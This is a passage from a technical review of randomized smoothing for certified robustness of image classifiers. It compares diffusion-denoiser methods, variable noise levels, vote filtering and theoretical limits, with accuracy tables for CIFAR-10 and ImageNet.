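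Carlini and colleagues (2022) replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to estimate the noise in an image at many noise levels, so the same model serves every σ. It normally removes noise in many small steps, but here a single step at the level that matches σ is both faster and closer to the original image. If ε is the true noise in units of σ and ε̂ is the model's estimate, the denoised image is

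x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Any error in the model's noise estimate therefore stays in the image, multiplied by σ. Because the model minimises squared error, its best output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy copy. Under heavy noise these images differ, and their average can be a blur unlike any photograph in the classifier's training set.

Hedayatnia and colleagues call this mismatch a covariate shift, meaning that the classifier's inputs come from a different distribution than in training. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and the denoised image grew with σ, both in Euclidean terms and by a measure of perceived similarity. Their remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on the most misleading denoised images. For each training image they draw noise, change it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising,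 and train on the result:

minimise over the classifier: E[ max over ε of −log f(x̂(ε))_y ].

They approximate the maximum with one gradient step. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned on denoised images, but with purely random noise.

The table below compares the stages on CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer residual network in every row. Hedayatnia and colleagues do not give σ with these figures, but it is probably 0.50, judging by the radius and the clean accuracies.

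| Base classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained network | 66% | 22% |
| Denoiser and pretrained network | 62.0% | 23.0% |
| Same, fine-tuned on denoised images | 72.8% | 42.8% |
| Same, fine-tuned on the most misleading ones | 75.2% | 46.6% |

Denoising alone recovers none of the lost accuracy here. The denoising classifier of Sun and colleagues reached 73.5% at the same σ without fine-tuning, but it used a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, so most of its advantage over the plain method probably comes from the classifier. Fine-tuning adds about 11 points with the denoiser and the noise unchanged, so that part of the loss came from a mismatch between the classifier and its inputs, similar to the one that noise training addresses. The adversarial step adds another 2 points, less than the margin of error of about 4 points for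 500 test images.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.50, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 73% to 76%, and the adversarial version raised it to 79%. At σ = 1.00, fine-tuning raised it from 59% to 67%, and the adversarial version raised it to 68%. The plain method reaches only 57% at σ = 0.50 and 44% at σ = 1.00, so the gains over it are much larger than on CIFAR-10. However, Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points.

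On MNIST, denoising lowered clean accuracy. The best denoising classifier tested reached 96.0%, compared with 97.4% for plain noise training and more than 99% with a consistency term. A small network can learn to classify noisy digits directly, so an imperfect denoiser only adds errors.

### Was the information still there?

A denoiser's only input is the noisy copy. It can use general knowledge of what photographs look like, but it cannot restore details of the original photograph that the noise has erased. When a denoising classifier's majority vote is correct on an image that the noise-trained network got wrong, the noisy copies must still have contained enough information to identify the object.

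On this reasoning, at least two-thirds of ImageNet photographs remain recognisable under noise of σ = 1.00, give or take the sampling error, but the plain method classifies only 44% correctly. Of the 56 photographs in every hundred that it gets wrong, at least 24 must still be recognisable, so lost information cannot explain all of its errors. Those 24 errors also cannot come from a limit that smoothing places on the available labellings, because such a limit depends on σ and the inputs, and neither has changed. The ordinary limits of a residual network could still be a cause, since the ImageNet denoiser alone adds 552 million parameters.

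Smoothing still considerably reduces accuracy. The stronger networks are also more accurate without noise, so their smoothed accuracy should be compared with their own undefended accuracy. Vision transformers of the kind that Sun and colleagues used typically classify about 98% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The table shows how many percentage points each method loses from its undefended accuracy.

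| Noise level σ | Loss with plain smoothing (from 94%) | Loss with denoising and a transformer (from 98%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17 points | 11 points |
| 0.50 | 28 points | 25 points |
| 1.00 | 47 points | 50 points |

Without fine-tuning, the better base classifier reduces the accuracy loss under light noise but hardly changes it under heavy noise. At σ = 1.00 on CIFAR-10, the loss may occur mainly because the noise destroys information, since the images are so small. The measurements cannot confirm this, because an even better classifier might recognise more of the noisy images.

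### Varying the noise from image to image

Using the same σ for every image seems wasteful, because an image far from any other class can take more noise than one near a boundary before the vote changes. But the guarantee compares the vote at x with the vote at every nearby input, and the usual proof assumes the same noise at both, so it does not cover a σ that varies between inputs.

Súkeník and colleagues worked out what happens when the noise differs. Let an input have noise level σ₀ and a vote share p for the winning class, let a neighbour have a lower level σ₁, and let N be the number of dimensions. With ρ = σ₁/σ₀, they prove that no certificate based on the vote share can cover the neighbour if

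ln(ρ²) + 1 − ρ² < 2 ln(1 − p)/N.

For p = 99.9%, the neighbour's noise level must be at least 90.8% of σ₀ on MNIST, 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet, no matter how close the neighbour is.

The restriction comes from the length of the noise. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.50 has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. At σ = 0.45, the length is about 24.9. The noisy copies at these two levels therefore lie in separate shells around the image. A base classifier could return a different class in each shell, and the guarantee must hold even for that classifier. As the dimension grows, the shells become thinner relative to their size, so the tolerance for differences in σ shrinks.

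Súkeník and colleagues then built a method that stays within the limit. Its noise level σ increases with an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images. In the experiments on clean accuracy, the increase was at most 1% per unit of distance, so σ could differ by no more than 22% even between two CIFAR-10 images 20 apart. Over eight runs, clean accuracy with varying and constant noise was 85.2% and 85.1% at σ = 0.12, 78.0% and 79.2% at σ = 0.25, and 67.3% and 67.4% at σ = 0.50. They found none of these differences significant. They also showed that several earlier methods, which were reported to gain a lot from choosing σ separately for each test image, had no valid proof for their certificates.

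Sun and colleagues avoid the restriction by letting σ change abruptly. They prove that if σ is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and the ordinary certified radius at x is R, the prediction is certified up to the smaller of R_σ and R. The ordinary proof applies within R_σ of x because every input there uses the same σ, and beyond that distance σ can change by any amount.

R_σ is the certified radius of a second smoothed classifier, which is trained to choose among noise levels such as 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. The vote on the noise level and the vote on the image's class can each fail, so their failure probabilities add up. Choosing the noise and certifying the prediction took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

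Their ImageNet results allow a comparison with fixed noise. The cascade in the last row is an earlier method by Jeong and Shin (2024), which uses the heaviest noise that still gives a certified prediction. All rows use a diffusion denoiser, and only the last two include fine-tuning.

| Noise | Clean (radius 0) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.50 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
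| Fixed, σ = 1.00 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen per image, pretrained classifier | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Chosen per image, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |

Sun and colleagues' method, which they present as a better compromise across all radii, beats the cascade at radii 0.5 to 1.5. But a fixed σ of 0.50 is at least as good up to radius 1.5, without any fine-tuning. The variable noise helps only at radius 2.0, which σ = 0.50 cannot certify, and a fixed σ of 1.00 certifies more images at that radius. Similarly, on CIFAR-10 with the pretrained classifier, choosing the noise per image gives 68.3% clean accuracy, while a fixed σ of 0.50 gives 73.5% and certifies more images at radii 0.5 to 1.5.

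Part of the reason is that the second classifier learns to pick the noise level that gives the largest certified radius, even when a lower level would give a safer vote for the right class. It must also make this choice under noise at least as strong as the highest level available.

The cascade is the more promising design for clean accuracy. It certifies about as many images at radius 2.0 as a fixed σ of 1.00 does, and its clean accuracy is 19 percentage points higher. Some of that gain must come from fine-tuning the denoiser, but the result suggests that much of the accuracy loss at σ = 1.00 is on images that did not need so much noise or could not be certified at a large radius anyway.

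### Discarding unhelpful copies

A defender could keep the same noise and ignore noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure, but Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the radius computed from the remaining votes can be false. The usual formula gives a larger radius because those votes are more often unanimous.

The guarantee applies to the probability that a noisy copy falls in a fixed region. A class's share of the retained votes is that kind of probability divided by the probability that a copy is retained, which also changes as the input moves. In their one-dimensional example, σ is 1, and the classifier assigns copies below −1 to one class, assigns copies above 1 to another, and discards the rest. At the input −0.1, the first class has 57.6% of the retained votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But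 the prediction changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

A valid certificate counts discarded copies as part of the total. In the example, the left class then has 18.4% of all copies and the right class 13.6%, and the full two-class-share formula gives

½(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = 0.1,

which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

Khilji and colleagues tested a published filter that keeps only noisy copies with a confidence above 90%. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, a valid calculation shows that the filter lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 39.2% to 32.0%. The invalid calculation gives 60.1%, an apparent gain of 21 points that comes from an error in the certificate. They also searched near 128 images for inputs that would expose false certificates, and confirmed a change of class inside the claimed radius for 12 of the images.

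Some filters permit larger radii. The usual formula remains valid if the retained region is convex. For one non-convex filter, Khilji and colleagues proved a bound on the spread of the retained copies. This bound let them certify 381 of 2,000 images at radius 0.5, compared with none for the total-count method and 529 for ordinary smoothing without a filter.

### Could a tighter certificate allow less noise?

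A certificate does not affect the vote, so at a fixed σ it cannot change clean accuracy. A tighter certificate could reduce the accuracy loss by giving the same radius with less noise. Cohen and colleagues' radius is already the largest that can be proved from the vote shares at x alone, so improving on it requires more information about the base classifier.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* also uses the rate at which the vote share changes as the input moves. For example, suppose the winning class has 90% of the votes at x and small moves in any direction leave this share unchanged. This rules out the usual worst case, a half-space, because its vote share changes at the fastest possible rate. The new worst case is a slab centred on x, with two parallel boundaries each 1.64σ from x. The input has to move about 1.64σ before the share drops to one half, compared with 1.28σ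 for the half-space.

To certify a radius of 0.64, σ could therefore fall from 0.50 to 0.39. By interpolation between the CIFAR-10 accuracies of Cohen and colleagues, this would recover about 5 of the 28 percentage points lost. These figures are for a flat vote share, which is the most favourable case. The advantage shrinks as the vote becomes more decisive, and at a share of 99% the radius grows by only 11%. Estimating the vote share's rate of change in thousands of dimensions also requires more votes.

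### Is there a floor?

For any classifier, smoothed or not, the certified radii of two inputs from different classes cannot add up to more than the distance between them. For photographs, this limit allows much larger radii than current methods achieve. Two images 10 apart could both have a radius of 5, while the radii in the tables above go no higher than 2.

Noise sets a second limit, which comes from the formula for the radius. An image with a certified radius of r needs a vote share of at least Φ(r/σ). Let B be the highest noisy accuracy that any base classifier could reach at this σ. Averaging over the test images then gives

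certified accuracy at r ≤ B / Φ(r/σ).

If B were 50% at σ = 1.00, for example, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 could not exceed 59%, however the base classifier was trained. The same B would not limit clean accuracy, because the base classifier would only need to be right on a bare majority of the noisy copies of each image. Nobody knows B for photographs, and the networks above only show that it is higher than earlier results suggested.

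### Limits for other kinds of attack

Several impossibility results from 2020 concern attacks measured in ℓp norms with p above 2, especially the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. People sometimes read them as limits on smoothing in general.

Certifying against small changes to every value in an image can require a lot of Gaussian noise. An attack that changes each of d values by up to η has a Euclidean length of up to η√d. For η = 8/255, that is 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Certifying a radius of 12.2 with 100,000 votes requires a σ of at least 3.2, but with the plain method, accuracy on ImageNet already falls to 44% at σ = 1.00.

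Other noise distributions do not solve this:

- Blum and colleagues proved that if noise certifies an ℓp radius of η for every base classifier, with p above 2, its standard deviation in almost every pixel must grow at least in proportion to η·d^(1/2 − 1/p). For ℓ∞, this is η√d.
- Kumar and colleagues considered noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. For a broad family of such distributions, the largest ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), so none improves on the Gaussian's dependence on dimension.
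- Yang and colleagues reached a similar limit for methods that use only the vote shares. In high dimensions, these cannot achieve useful certified accuracy against ℓ∞ changes much larger than about 1/√d.

At p = 2, the exponent 1/2 − 1/p is zero, so the dimension has no effect. These results give no reason to expect Euclidean radii to shrink or clean accuracy to fall as images get larger. The averaging construction of Cohen and colleagues doubles the Euclidean radius at the same accuracy when the width and height of an image double. The results cover only guarantees that must hold for every base classifier with the same votes, so they don't rule out ℓ∞ certificates that use knowledge of a particular network.

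### The best accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The highest figures in the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here all come from diffusion denoisers. The noise level in the third row is inferred from the radius and accuracy, as before.

| Data set | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% at radius 0.5 | Sun and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 73.5% | 28.6% at radius 1.0 | Sun and colleagues |
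| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 75.2% | 46.6% at radius 1.0 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 79% | 64% at radius 1.0 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 68% | 40% at radius 2.0 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

Sun and colleagues used pretrained classifiers for their two rows, while the other three rows include adversarial fine-tuning. Their ImageNet classifier was a BEiT-v2 transformer, which typically reaches about 86% accuracy without a defence. It therefore loses about 7 points at σ = 0.50 and 18 points at σ = 1.00, compared with 19 and 32 points for the plain method in 2019. The test used only 100 images, so the true losses could be 8 or 9 points higher or lower.
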